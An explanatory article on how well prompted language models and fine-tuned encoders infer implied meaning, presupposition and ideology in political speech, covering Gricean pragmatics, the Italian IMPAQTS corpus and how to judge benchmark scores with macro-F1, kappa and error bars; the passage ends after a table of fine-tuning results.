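# Can prompted language models infer implied meaning and ideology in political text?

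## Implied political meaning and the models tested on it

Political speakers regularly imply things they do not state, and listeners infer them from the wording, the occasion and what they know of the speaker. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning in use, has examined this process for half a century. Computer scientists and linguists now also ask whether large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can make the same inferences when simply asked to.

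*They want to pretend not to understand* (Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle, 2025) gives an example of implied meaning from an Italian political speech. The speaker said that "Italy doesn't need another government led by Monti" and that the last thing the country needed was "another government that is a slave to the banks". (Mario Monti, an economist, was prime minister from 2011 to 2013.) According to the linguists who annotated the speech, the remark implies that Monti's government is a slave to the banks.

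The speaker stated only an opinion about what Italy needs. The charge against Monti is an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without stating it and the hearer infers from the words and the situation. The word "another" adds two *presuppositions*, which are things the speaker treats as already accepted. One is that Italy has had a government under Monti, which nobody would dispute. The other is that it has had a government enslaved to the banks, which Monti's supporters certainly would dispute. The speaker also opposes Monti's return, and a reader may guess at the speaker's ideology from the remark. That guess is the least reliable of these inferences, because hostility to banks is found on both the radical left and the nationalist right. To make it, the reader needs to know the speaker's party or see the rest of the speech.

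### How hearers work out an implicature

Most work on the subject, including the tests of language models, goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is normally a cooperative effort with some purpose that the parties accept. Hence the Cooperative Principle: make the contribution that this purpose requires at this stage of the exchange. Under it fall four groups of maxims:

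- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more (Grice had doubts about the second half).
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Speakers can break a maxim so openly that the hearer cannot blame carelessness or deceit. Grice's best-known case is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The writer taught the candidate and knows that the reader wants more. The letter makes sense only if the writer thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it.

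Someone who says *p* conversationally implicates *q* when three conditions hold: hearers can presume that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the principle behind them; the speaker would have to think *q* for the utterance to fit that presumption; and the speaker expects hearers to be able to work this out. The remark about Monti meets all three. Nothing suggests that the speaker has changed the subject, yet the second sentence would have nothing to do with the first if Monti's government had not served the banks. So the speaker must think that it did serve them, and knows that the audience can work this out.

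Grice also lists what a hearer needs for this: the conventional meaning of the words and the identity of the people they refer to, the principle and its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides have all of these. A transcript supplies the words and some of the context. A model must learn from another source who Monti was and what Italians held against the banks in those years.

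Implicatures differ in how much of this material they call for. Gregori, Paci and Saccone (2026), in *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026*, illustrate three kinds from Italian speeches:

- A *particularized* conversational implicature depends on the particular occasion. In 1991 Tina Anselmi observed that women had historically been outside power, and therefore carried no legacy of a power that might have corrupted them. In that setting the listener gathers that the men who held power do carry it.
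- A *generalized* conversational implicature normally comes with a form of words, whatever the occasion. Francesco Storace's "we do not run away from difficulties" (2011) suggests that others do.
- A *conventional* implicature belongs to the meaning of an expression. When Pino Rauti complained in 1978 of having heard no serious statement, "not even on this matter", the words "not even" conveyed that there were other matters on which he had heard none.

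Cancellation helps separate them. A politician who says that some ministers lied normally implies that not all of them did, but can add "in fact, all of them" without contradiction. A speaker who says "not even on this matter" cannot cancel the implication this way. The boundaries are still unclear. Anselmi's sentence opens with "therefore", Grice's own example of a word that carries a conventional implicature, yet the annotators labeled the passage as particularized. A label records only one of the several implied meanings that a passage can carry.

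Grice's theory explains implicatures better than it predicts them, which matters to anyone building a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry shows that the reasoning that takes a hearer from "some athletes smoke" to "not all do" would equally yield "not several do", which hardly anyone infers. The entry also reports the objection that many conversations are between adversaries, where nobody should presume cooperation. Political speech is an obvious example. In *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, Gotzner (2026) tested about 120 American voters on 1 November 2024, days before the presidential election. They read short statements attributed to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and judged, for instance, whether "likely" should be taken to mean "likely but not certain". Voters drew such implicatures more often from their own side's candidate. Two competent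 readers can therefore infer different meanings from the same sentence. Since no formula yields the right answer either, test makers have to rely on human annotators for the *gold label*, the answer they count as correct.

### Presupposition, framing, stance and ideology

A presupposition is something that a speaker treats as already accepted. It is usually signalled by a recognisable word or construction, called a *trigger*. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (Garassino, Masia and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from election rallies. Giorgia Meloni's promise to demolish "the Euromonster" presupposes, through the definite article, that there is one. Nicola Zingaretti's call to get Italy back on track presupposes that it is off track. The usual test is whether the presupposition survives negation. "John did not stop smoking" still presupposes that he used to smoke, and the remark about Monti, also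 a negative sentence, still presupposes his earlier government.

Listeners need not already hold the presupposed belief. "Make America great again" presupposes that America was once great and no longer is (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025, *Presupposition*), and both claims are open to dispute. Linguists say that a listener who does not challenge a presupposition, for the sake of the conversation, *accommodates* it.

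The line between presupposition and conventional implicature is partly a matter of terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "again" and "stop" as triggers of conventional implicature, while Garassino and colleagues count them as presupposition triggers. To label passages as one or the other, a model must therefore infer what the speaker meant and also follow the same classification as the annotators.

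The other three terms describe a text at a larger scale. *Framing* is presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out over others. The attack on Monti frames the choice of a government as a question of independence from finance, while another opponent might have talked about pensions or the lack of an electoral mandate. Those opponents would share a *stance*, the position a text takes for or against a particular target, even if the text doesn't name it. A speech about slaves to the banks could oppose Monti without mentioning him. An *ideology label* is a category such as left, centre or right that someone assigns to a text, an author or an outlet. An author's or outlet's label may not fit every text. A right-wing politician can give a speech on flood defences with nothing right-wing in it, and a tester who labels the speech by the politician's party will mark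 a correct answer of "can't tell" as an error.

### Why politicians leave things unsaid

Implying a claim appeals to politicians because implied content is easier to disown and listeners examine it less. Gotzner describes indirect wording as a loophole, since a speaker who is openly challenged can deny having meant the implied part. Politicians also address crowds with mixed beliefs, and an indirect phrase can reach supporters without harming the politician's public image. In experiments by Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), reported in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, people considered speakers less committed to what they implicated than to what they said or presupposed, which supports part of this account.

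Deniability protects speakers less than it seems to, though. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, had 507 people read short stories in which one character misleads another and then, in half of the cases, denies having meant it. The denial made no significant difference to how much blame readers assigned, but a motive to mislead did. In a second experiment, people were quite willing to reinterpret the original words once they learned that the implied meaning was false. So a denial may make the audience less sure what the speaker meant without reducing how much they blame the speaker. The stories were about private life, and partisans may well be more lenient with their own side.

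Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies*, proposes a reason why each device reduces scrutiny. Hearers assemble an implicature partly from their own knowledge, so it feels like their own conclusion. A presupposition is presented as something they already know, for which the speaker isn't responsible. The evidence is better for presuppositions. Giunta and colleagues showed 86 Italians a cartoon about a cat and then played them sentences containing false details. Participants noticed a false detail less often when the speaker presupposed it ("the cat did not like the combs") than when she asserted it ("there were combs, and the cat didn't like them"). The effect may not carry over to party rallies, where listeners are more guarded. If it does, politicians have a reason to presuppose their most doubtful claims, and analysts have a reason to want a machine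 that can spell those claims out.

### How the models produce an answer

Researchers have tried two main sorts of model on this material. The older one is the *fine-tuned encoder*, usually a descendant of BERT, which Google released in 2018, or of its successor RoBERTa. An encoder cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Successive layers adjust every token's vector in the light of the tokens on both sides of it, until a single vector *h* can stand for the passage. A small classifier then computes a score for each possible label *k*:

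s_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k and b_k are weights belonging to that label. The classifier turns the scores into probabilities,

P(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and the label with the highest probability is the answer. At first the classifier's weights are arbitrary. The encoder brings some general knowledge of the language from *pretraining*, in which it learned to fill in words missing from ordinary text, but nothing connects that knowledge to the labels. Fine-tuning makes the connection. The tester supplies texts with their gold labels, and a training procedure shifts the weights, normally those of the encoder too, so as to reduce −log P(gold label).

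Labelling examples is therefore the part that takes the most work. In the Italian competition that Gregori and colleagues organised, one team built its classifier on UmBERTo, an encoder for Italian. The classifier's input combined a vector for the whole passage with one for the part being classified. The organisers provided 456 labelled excerpts for training models to distinguish the three kinds of implicature, and each excerpt required three expert annotators and a reviewer. The team used Google's Gemini model to generate more.

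A *prompted model* needs no classifier for the task. It is a generative model such as GPT or Llama, and it continues text. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = Π_t P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Developers have usually trained these models further to follow instructions, but the tester does not change their weights. If the prompt ends in a yes-or-no question, the model will normally answer "yes" or "no", and the tester's script converts that answer into a label. Testers can then score both kinds of model with the same measure, commonly macro-F1, which counts every class equally.

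Paci and colleagues used the three common types of prompt. Their *zero-shot* prompt, an instruction with no solved examples, asked the model to explain the implicit content of a passage and told it to look in the last sentence. Their *few-shot* prompt put four solved examples first, two implicatures and two presuppositions. Every example contained something implied, so none showed the model a case where the right answer is "nothing". *Chain-of-thought* prompting has the model write intermediate steps before its answer, which can change the answer because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Their chain-of-thought prompt used steps adapted from the annotators' instructions and also explained what implicatures and presuppositions are. Any difference between that prompt and the zero-shot one could come from the definitions as easily as from the steps.

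Developers train *reasoning models*, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write out long intermediate steps before they reply, whether or not the prompt asks for them. "Zero-shot" therefore covers two different procedures. An ordinary chat model in 2023 often answered a zero-shot prompt immediately, while a reasoning model in 2026 can write pages of working first in response to the same prompt.

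Prompting needs no labelled data apart from the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt and the gold labels that any test needs for scoring. Nearly everything else must come from pretraining, including the language, the politics, who Monti was, and what words like "implicature" mean. This is why researchers care how a prompted model compares with a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder that does well may have learned only the patterns of one set of speeches and one team of annotators. Unless the test was in its pretraining data, a prompted model has had no training for the task, so people take a high score as evidence of a general ability to understand what speakers mean.

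A poor score is harder to interpret. For their zero-shot baseline, Gregori and colleagues asked the model whether a marked passage contained an implicit meaning that was "not bona fide true", and allowed only a yes or no answer. The phrase is the annotators' term for content that listeners take as true but that the speaker conveys strategically, often to manipulate. An encoder can learn that usage from hundreds of labelled examples, but the prompted model was given only the phrase. A wrong answer might therefore mean that the model missed the implication, or that it detected the implication but misinterpreted the question.

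## Choosing what to compare a score with

Whether a score of 0.60 is impressive or worthless depends on the measure, the number of labels, how common each label is, and how well people do at the same task. A reader can check most published scores with a few short calculations.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. Every item counts the same, so common labels dominate. Testers who care about rare labels also work out two figures for each label k:

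precision_k = items correctly labelled k / items the model labelled k

recall_k = items correctly labelled k / items with gold label k

Precision falls when the model uses a label too freely, and recall falls when it misses cases. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

F1_k = 2 · precision_k · recall_k / (precision_k + recall_k)

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the n labels:

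macro-F1 = (F1_1 + … + F1_n) / n

In an invented test, a model reads 100 passages about a new tax and decides whether each is against it, for it or neutral.

| Gold label | Model: against | Model: for | Model: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| For | 8 | 21 | 1 | 30 |
| Neutral | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 64 | 31 | 5 | 100 |

The model gets 50 + 21 + 2 = 73 passages right, so its accuracy is 0.73. For "against", precision is 50/64 = 0.78 and recall is 50/60 = 0.83, which gives an F1 of 0.81. Calculated the same way, the "for" class has an F1 of 0.69 and the "neutral" class, where the model found two of the ten passages, has only 0.27. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, 0.59, so the neutral class has a third of the weight even though it contains only a tenth of the passages.

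Some papers use the name "macro-F1" for another formula, which averages precision and recall over the labels first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the two results can differ by up to 0.5 and can rank models differently. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulated case in which the usual formula gives 0.44 and the other gives 0.55 for the same answers. Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found a formula in fewer than a quarter of 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions.

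### What a model can score without reading the text

A model that always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 for that label, and a precision equal to the label's share of the test, p. All the other labels get an F1 of 0. Hence

macro-F1 = (1/n) · 2p / (1 + p)

With two equal classes this is ½ · 1/1.5 = 0.33. A model that randomly guesses label k with probability q_k will get an F1 of about 2·p_k·q_k / (p_k + q_k) for that label on a large test. The table gives accuracy first and macro-F1 second.

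| Classes | Always the largest class | Guessing, all labels equally likely | Guessing in proportion to the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Three equal | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 60, 30 and 10 percent | 0.60 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.33 |

When classes are unequal in size, the constant answer has the best accuracy and the worst macro-F1. Opitz shows that guessing among n classes cannot raise macro-F1 above 1/n, and reaches 1/n only if the guesses match the class frequencies. A sensible minimum baseline is therefore the largest class's share for accuracy and 1/n for macro-F1.

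The uneven split in the last row is realistic. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) describes an entry in CLARITY, a competition to recognise evasive answers by US presidents. Of the training answers, 59 percent were ambivalent, 31 percent were clear replies and 10 percent were clear refusals. In the public test set of 308 answers, 67 percent were ambivalent, so a program that labels every answer "ambivalent" has an accuracy of 0.67 and a macro-F1 of 0.27.

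A model can have a macro-F1 below 1/n and still have learned something. Suppose a prompted model is asked whether each of 200 passages implies something. It answers "yes" for 95 of the 100 that do and 85 of the 100 that don't. Its accuracy is 0.55, slightly better than random guessing, but its macro-F1 is 0.46. The model can tell the passages apart to some extent, but it answers "yes" far too often. The recall for each label, 0.95 for "yes" and 0.15 for "no", shows both.

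### Rules, encoders and people

A rule that counts shared words is often a stronger baseline than constant answers or guesses. Suppose a test quotes the remark about Monti and asks whether it implies that his government is a slave to the banks or that his government neglected the south. The rule picks the statement that shares more words with the passage. It gets this item right because "slave" and "banks" appear in both the passage and the correct statement, but it never checks whether one follows from the other. If a language model does no better than the rule, its score is no evidence that it infers anything. Test makers can defeat the rule by writing wrong options that reuse the passage's words.

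An encoder fine-tuned on the same labels is a harder standard, since it can pick up any regularity in the labelled examples, including some that have little to do with meaning. *Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 on identifying the party of Canadian Twitter users from their tweets around the 2021 election. On a test set of 643 users, RoBERTa scored 0.82 and GPT-3.5 0.75, in an F1 average that gives larger classes more weight. A political scientist then read the tweets of 180 users sampled from those on whom just one of the two models was right. The expert's answers were much closer to GPT-3.5's than to RoBERTa's. The researchers concluded that RoBERTa owed its lead to patterns such as which hashtag each group preferred.

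Some encoders can classify text without being trained on the test's own labels. *Political DEBATE* (2024) introduced two small encoders that classify political text zero-shot, by judging whether a statement follows from the passage. Comparing a prompted model with one of these shows which is better without training on the test's labels, but not how the prompted model compares with an encoder trained on them.

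Human readers are the most relevant standard for a claim about understanding, if they see the same text as the model and did not supply the gold labels. Their answers also show whether the text contains the answer. Yu and colleagues took their gold labels from users' profiles. The political scientist, who saw only the tweets, named the same party for 76 of the 180 users and could not place 54. These were disputed cases and so harder than average, but a low score on such items is weak evidence about anyone's reading ability.

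### How far annotators agree

If annotators often disagree about the right answer, a model cannot be expected to match them every time. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

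Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 passages. If each says "implies something" for half the passages, P_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. If each says it for 90, so that all 80 agreements are on that label, P_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60 percent of the items. Kappas from tests with different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

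Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. P_o becomes the average share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, and P_e is the sum of the squared label frequencies. Suppose three annotators label 100 passages, using three labels with overall frequencies of 60, 30 and 10 percent. They agree unanimously on 70 passages and split two to one on the other 30. On a split passage, one of the three pairs agrees, so P_o = 0.70 + 0.30/3 = 0.80. P_e is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and kappa is 0.34/0.54 = 0.63. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report on CLARITY, follows a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* points out that the scale's inventors called its cut-offs arbitrary.

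The meaning of these figures for a model depends on how the testers set the gold label. In the invented example, a model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen annotator on 90 percent of passages (the 70 unanimous ones and two thirds of the other 30). If the gold label comes from one annotator, 0.90 is about the best a model can do by reading well, and 0.97 would be suspicious. If it comes from the majority, a model can reach 1.00, but it gains the last points only by agreeing with two annotators against the third.

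A model can be more accurate than the annotators even when they mostly agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy, assuming that annotators tend to be right about the same items. The limit is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves. Here that is √((3 + 6 · 0.80)/9) = 0.93, and a model could in principle exceed it. However, the proof requires every item to have one true answer. Gotzner's voters drew different implicatures from the same words, which is a reason to doubt that political implicatures always have one.

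Agreement also varies with the annotators. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had annotators look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. Under the same guidelines, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works much like kappa, ranged from 0.22 in one batch to 0.75 in another, largely depending on who was in the team. Pairs of annotators agreed 73 percent of the time overall. A program that always answered "nothing unstated" would match the final label on 66 percent of the tweets, so the gap in scores between a useless program and a trained linguist is small.

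Some tests allow for disagreement between annotators by accepting more than one answer. In CLARITY's final test, a system was right if it matched either of two annotators. This is reasonable for ambiguous material, but it raises every score, including that of a system that always gives the same answer. The minimum score used for comparison therefore has to be calculated under the same rule.

### Sampling error

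A test set is a sample of the passages that testers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on N independent items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

About 95 percent of the time, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy. At a measured accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is 0.037 with 150 items and 0.030 with 240, so the intervals are 0.63 to 0.77 and 0.64 to 0.76. On a yes-or-no test with equal classes, a model needs an accuracy of roughly 0.58 on 150 items, or 0.57 on 240, for the interval to exclude 0.50, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

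The formula is unreliable for small groups of items. It gives a model that gets 20 out of 20 right a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even at 100 items the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from 0.84 to 1.

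Macro-F1 is less certain than accuracy when a class is rare. In a worked example by Takahashi and colleagues with 100 items, seven of them in the smallest class, accuracy is 0.87 ± 0.07 and macro-F1 is 0.69 ± 0.13. CLARITY's finer task has nine labels, one of which had only four items in the public test set. If a model finds two of those four items rather than all four, with no false alarms, its F1 on that label is 0.33 lower and its macro-F1 is almost 0.04 lower.

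Political test items also tend to come in groups from the same speech or interview, and a model that misreads one answer may well misread the next. With m items per source and a correlation ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a correlation between items from the same source (ρ) of 0.74 for variants of the same maths question and about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same project. If a test has 240 items from 40 interviews and ρ is 0.1 (a guess), the variance of the score is 1.5 times what it would be with independent items, so the test is as precise as one with 160 independent items. CLARITY's final test was about this size, with 237 items from 43 interviews.

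### A fair comparison between a prompted model and an encoder

Both models should answer the same items, and the tester should compare their answers item by item. Suppose that on 240 items a prompted model scores 0.70 and an encoder 0.65. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a gap of 0.05 ± 0.08, which could be due to chance. But if the prompted model alone was right on 20 items and the encoder alone on 8, the two did equally well on the other 212. Pairing the answers then shrinks the margin to ± 0.04, and the prompted model's lead is probably real. Miller recommends this paired method wherever possible. It requires each model's answers to individual items, which many papers don't publish.

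Which model scores higher can also depend on the test items. On CLARITY's 308 public items, Sage and Greco found that RoBERTa-large beat a prompted GPT-5.2, with a macro-F1 of 0.66 against 0.63; on the hidden test, GPT-5.2 beat an ensemble of RoBERTa models by 0.74 to 0.72. Both gaps are within the margin of error for tests of this size.

The models being compared also need the same context. RoBERTa cuts off its input at 512 tokens, which may exclude the end of a long answer that a prompted model receives in full. CLARITY's annotators had the whole interview, while the systems received extracted questions and answers. If a label depends on something said earlier in the interview, a system's error may be due only to the missing context.

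The prompt should also define every label. The Italian baseline's prompt left "not bona fide true" unexplained. Sage and Greco's prompt has a test for each of the nine labels, an order in which to apply them and rules for close calls. They call it zero-shot, although it also contains short solved examples. Testers should settle the prompt's wording using items outside the test set. Yu and colleagues reported the better of each generative model's zero-shot and few-shot scores, which gives those models two attempts at the test.

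Finally, the test should include speakers or events that are absent from the training data. Otherwise, an encoder may learn that a certain president usually dodges, and choose a label based on who is speaking instead of what the answer says. When Sage and Greco put all of each president's answers in either the training or the validation data, RoBERTa-large's macro-F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The test set stayed the same and could still include presidents from the training data, so the drop does not measure performance on new speakers. The condition is harder to meet for a prompted model, because its pretraining data probably covered every well-known politician. Speeches given after its training data ends are the safest choice.

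### Checklist for a published score

- Find out which measure it is and, for macro-F1, which formula.
- From the class sizes, work out what a constant answer and random guessing would score.
- Look at recall for each label, and at how many items the rarest label has.
- Count the items and the speeches they come from. With 150 independent items, allow about 0.07 or 0.08 either way for accuracy.
- Check who set the gold labels, how often they agreed, and whether more than one answer counted as correct.
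- See whether a word-overlap rule, a trained encoder and human readers took the same test with the same text.
- Read the prompt. It should define the labels, and the testers should have chosen it on other items.
- Check whether the speakers and events were new to the model.

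## Testing whether a model can explain and classify implied content

### A corpus with the implied meaning written out

The remark about Monti comes from IMPAQTS, a corpus of roughly 1,400 Italian political speeches given by 150 politicians between 1946 and 2023. Linguists have marked the implied content in the speeches and written it out. Three linguists annotated the speeches independently. A fourth expert then reviewed their work and wrote a final comment, which opens with a set phrase such as "it implies that" or "it presupposes that".

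The annotators marked only implied content that they considered questionable, meaning that the speaker conveys it without the audience noticing instead of relying on it in good faith. They would mark the charge that Monti's government served the banks, but not the presupposition that Monti had governed before, which is true and misleads nobody. A model that points out this presupposition has made a correct inference, but its answer won't match the annotators' comment.

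Paci and colleagues built IMPAQTS-PID from this corpus. It has 31,822 passages, of which 14,932 contain an implicature and 16,890 a presupposition. Each passage consists of the sentence with the implied content and the four sentences before it. The models received neither the speaker's name nor the date.

The choice of four sentences of context came from a small study. Nine linguists read 126 of the sentences with their comments, three linguists to a sentence, and judged whether a reader could infer the comment from the sentence alone. If not, they saw the preceding sentences one at a time, up to five. The sentence alone was enough in 75 percent of cases. Four sentences of context raised this to 88 percent, and a fifth hardly changed it. The linguists often disagreed about how much context a sentence needed, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.23 and 0.41 in the three groups of linguists.

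### Choosing among four explanations

In the larger of their two experiments, Paci and colleagues gave each model a passage and four comments, one written for that passage and three for others. The model had to choose one by letter. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, and three open models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. All four date from 2024 and were small even then, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would do.

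To make the wrong options plausible, the researchers used a program to sort all the comments into 450 topics, plus a leftover category for comments that fitted none. They drew each item's wrong options from the same category as the right one. This works for the 450 topics but not for the leftover category, whose comments share no topic. About 56 percent of the items are in that category, according to counts in the paper's appendix.

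The paper's sample question illustrates the result. A speaker complains of an "ultraliberal culture" that wants to dismantle social solidarity on the grounds that the country cannot afford it. The four options are that Russia has never given up its imperial past, that there is no effective incomes policy, that the ultraliberal right dismantles social solidarity as an unsustainable burden, and that "our vision is not sharp". Only the third is about the same subject as the passage, and it repeats most of a clause from it.

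The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The last column comes from the appendix, which lists how often each model chose each letter.

| Model | All items | Wrong options on the same topic | No common topic | All items, from the appendix counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 65 | 73 | 85 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 62 | 58 | 65 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 52 | 59 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43 | 40 | 48 | 48 |

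Random guessing would score 25 percent. A word-overlap rule, which here also counts shared phrases, scores 64 percent, better than all three open models. The rule does well partly because comments on presuppositions tend to reuse the speaker's words. For example, one speaker described a campaign of demonisation that had failed to bring down Silvio Berlusconi, and the comment is that the campaign had tried to bring him down.

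With almost 32,000 items, the sampling error is about half a point, so GPT-4o-mini's six-point lead over the rule is not due to chance. The lead is still weak evidence of inference, because a model could beat the rule by recognising which option is about the same subject as the passage, even when the wording differs. The researchers could have tested this with a rule that compares the meanings of whole sentences, but they did not report one. Their charts also show the same 64 percent baseline for both kinds of wrong option. The rule would probably do worse when all four options share a topic, so GPT-4o-mini's 65 percent on those items has no proper baseline.

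The researchers estimated the highest achievable score at 91 percent. No person took the test. They started from the 88 percent of cases in which the linguists had found the context sufficient, and assumed that a reader would get all of those right and guess on the rest:

0.88 + 0.25 · 0.12 = 0.91

The linguists knew the answer in advance and were told not to consider whether they could have found it themselves. An inference often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, so the estimate may be too high. It may also be too low, since a reader can often rule out three irrelevant options without being convinced by the fourth. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's measured score and the ceiling therefore depends on a guess about human readers.

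The size of that gap is also in doubt, because the appendix does not match the published scores. Its counts add up to 27,042 correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, or 85 percent instead of the published 70. At 85 percent, the model would be six points below the ceiling instead of 21, and two of the open models would beat the word-overlap rule. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The appendix tables contain a copying error, with one figure appearing twice in the same row for every model, but it affects only wrong answers and so cannot account for the discrepancy. The models rank the same either way, but the conclusion that even the best model falls far short depends on which figures are right.

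The score of the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, partly reflects the multiple-choice format. The model tended to choose the last options. By the appendix counts, it was right on 74 percent of the items where the answer was D but only 19 percent of those where it was A. The researchers had shuffled the options, so this bias could not raise the model's score, but it makes it hard to tell how much the model understood.

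### Explaining the implied content in free text

A multiple-choice test includes the correct answer among the options. In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini instead had to explain the implied content in its own words, using the zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts described earlier. Ten linguists rated 150 explanations for each type of prompt, half for implicatures and half for presuppositions. Only one linguist rated each explanation, so there is no measure of how much the linguists agreed.

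The experts rated 21 percent of the zero-shot explanations as fully correct and 39 percent as totally wrong. The figures were 21 and 38 percent for few-shot explanations, and 27 and 33 percent for those written with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o, a larger model, rated the same task more harshly, with about 60 percent totally wrong.

Paci and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought improves performance. The standard error of the difference in fully correct answers, treating the two sets as separate samples, is

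√(0.21 · 0.79 / 150 + 0.27 · 0.73 / 150) = 0.049

so the gain is 0.06 ± 0.10, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. If the model explained the same passages under both prompts, a paired comparison would be more precise. Even then the gain would stand out from chance only if the two prompts led to different verdicts on about 20 passages or fewer. The paper does not give the individual verdicts.

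The whole gain came from presuppositions, where the share of fully correct explanations rose from 17 to 29 percent, while for implicatures it fell from 25 to 24 percent. Since the chain-of-thought prompt also defined both terms, the definition of presupposition may have helped more than the reasoning steps did. The share of acceptable explanations, which includes partly correct ones, rose from about 60 to 65 percent, but here the rating rules favoured longer answers, because an explanation counted as "correct among various options" even if the right idea appeared only in an intermediate step and the model then dropped it.

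The instructions to the raters include a failed explanation. The speaker, from the left-wing list Liberi e Uguali, describes inequality as insecure and badly paid work and an old age without protection, and says the party is fighting all this so that Italy "restarts" by putting people's rights at the centre. The linguists' comment is "Italy is stalled". A country can only restart if it has stopped, so the speaker presupposes that Italy has stopped and doesn't argue for it.

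GPT-4o-mini instead wrote a paragraph describing strong criticism of working conditions, a suggestion that current policies are inadequate, a call for collective effort and hope for a better future. This fairly summarizes the speaker's attitude, and some of it is implied, but it leaves out the claim that Italy has come to a halt. Under the instructions, raters had to mark this answer totally wrong, however plausible it was, because they were judging whether it included the linguists' point.

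The prompt called for "the implicit content" of the passage, as if there were only one implication. It did not specify that the answer should be a single claim, or that a claim hidden in a verb mattered more than the speaker's general message. A linguist given the same instruction might well have written a similar paragraph. The 21 percent therefore reflects both how well the model understood the passage and how often it picked the same implication as the annotators.

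Similar answers could also receive opposite ratings. In another passage, the comment was that the left-wing government had damaged Italy's image. In the zero-shot answer, the crisis stemmed from poor governance and affected Italy's standing abroad, and the rater marked this totally wrong. In the chain-of-thought answer, "politicians" were to blame for the crisis of confidence and the declining image. The rater marked this totally correct, although it did not mention the left either.

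### What changes when the model sees how the annotators answer

Examples should help if part of the problem is that the model lacks information about what kind of answer the annotators want. Four examples made no difference to the overall score, but training on many more did help. *Teaching LLMs to unveil tendentious implicit contents of Italian political communication* (Paci, Gregori and Panunzi, 2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 25,000 examples from IMPAQTS-PID, each a passage paired with its comment. Three annotators then rated 50 new explanations from each model, with the majority rating taken as final. The table shows the percentage of fully correct explanations, along with the earlier results for GPT-4o-mini.

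| Model and method | Explanations rated | Implicatures | Presuppositions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 150 | 25 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 150 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-thought | 150 | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 50 | 17 | 73 | 46 |
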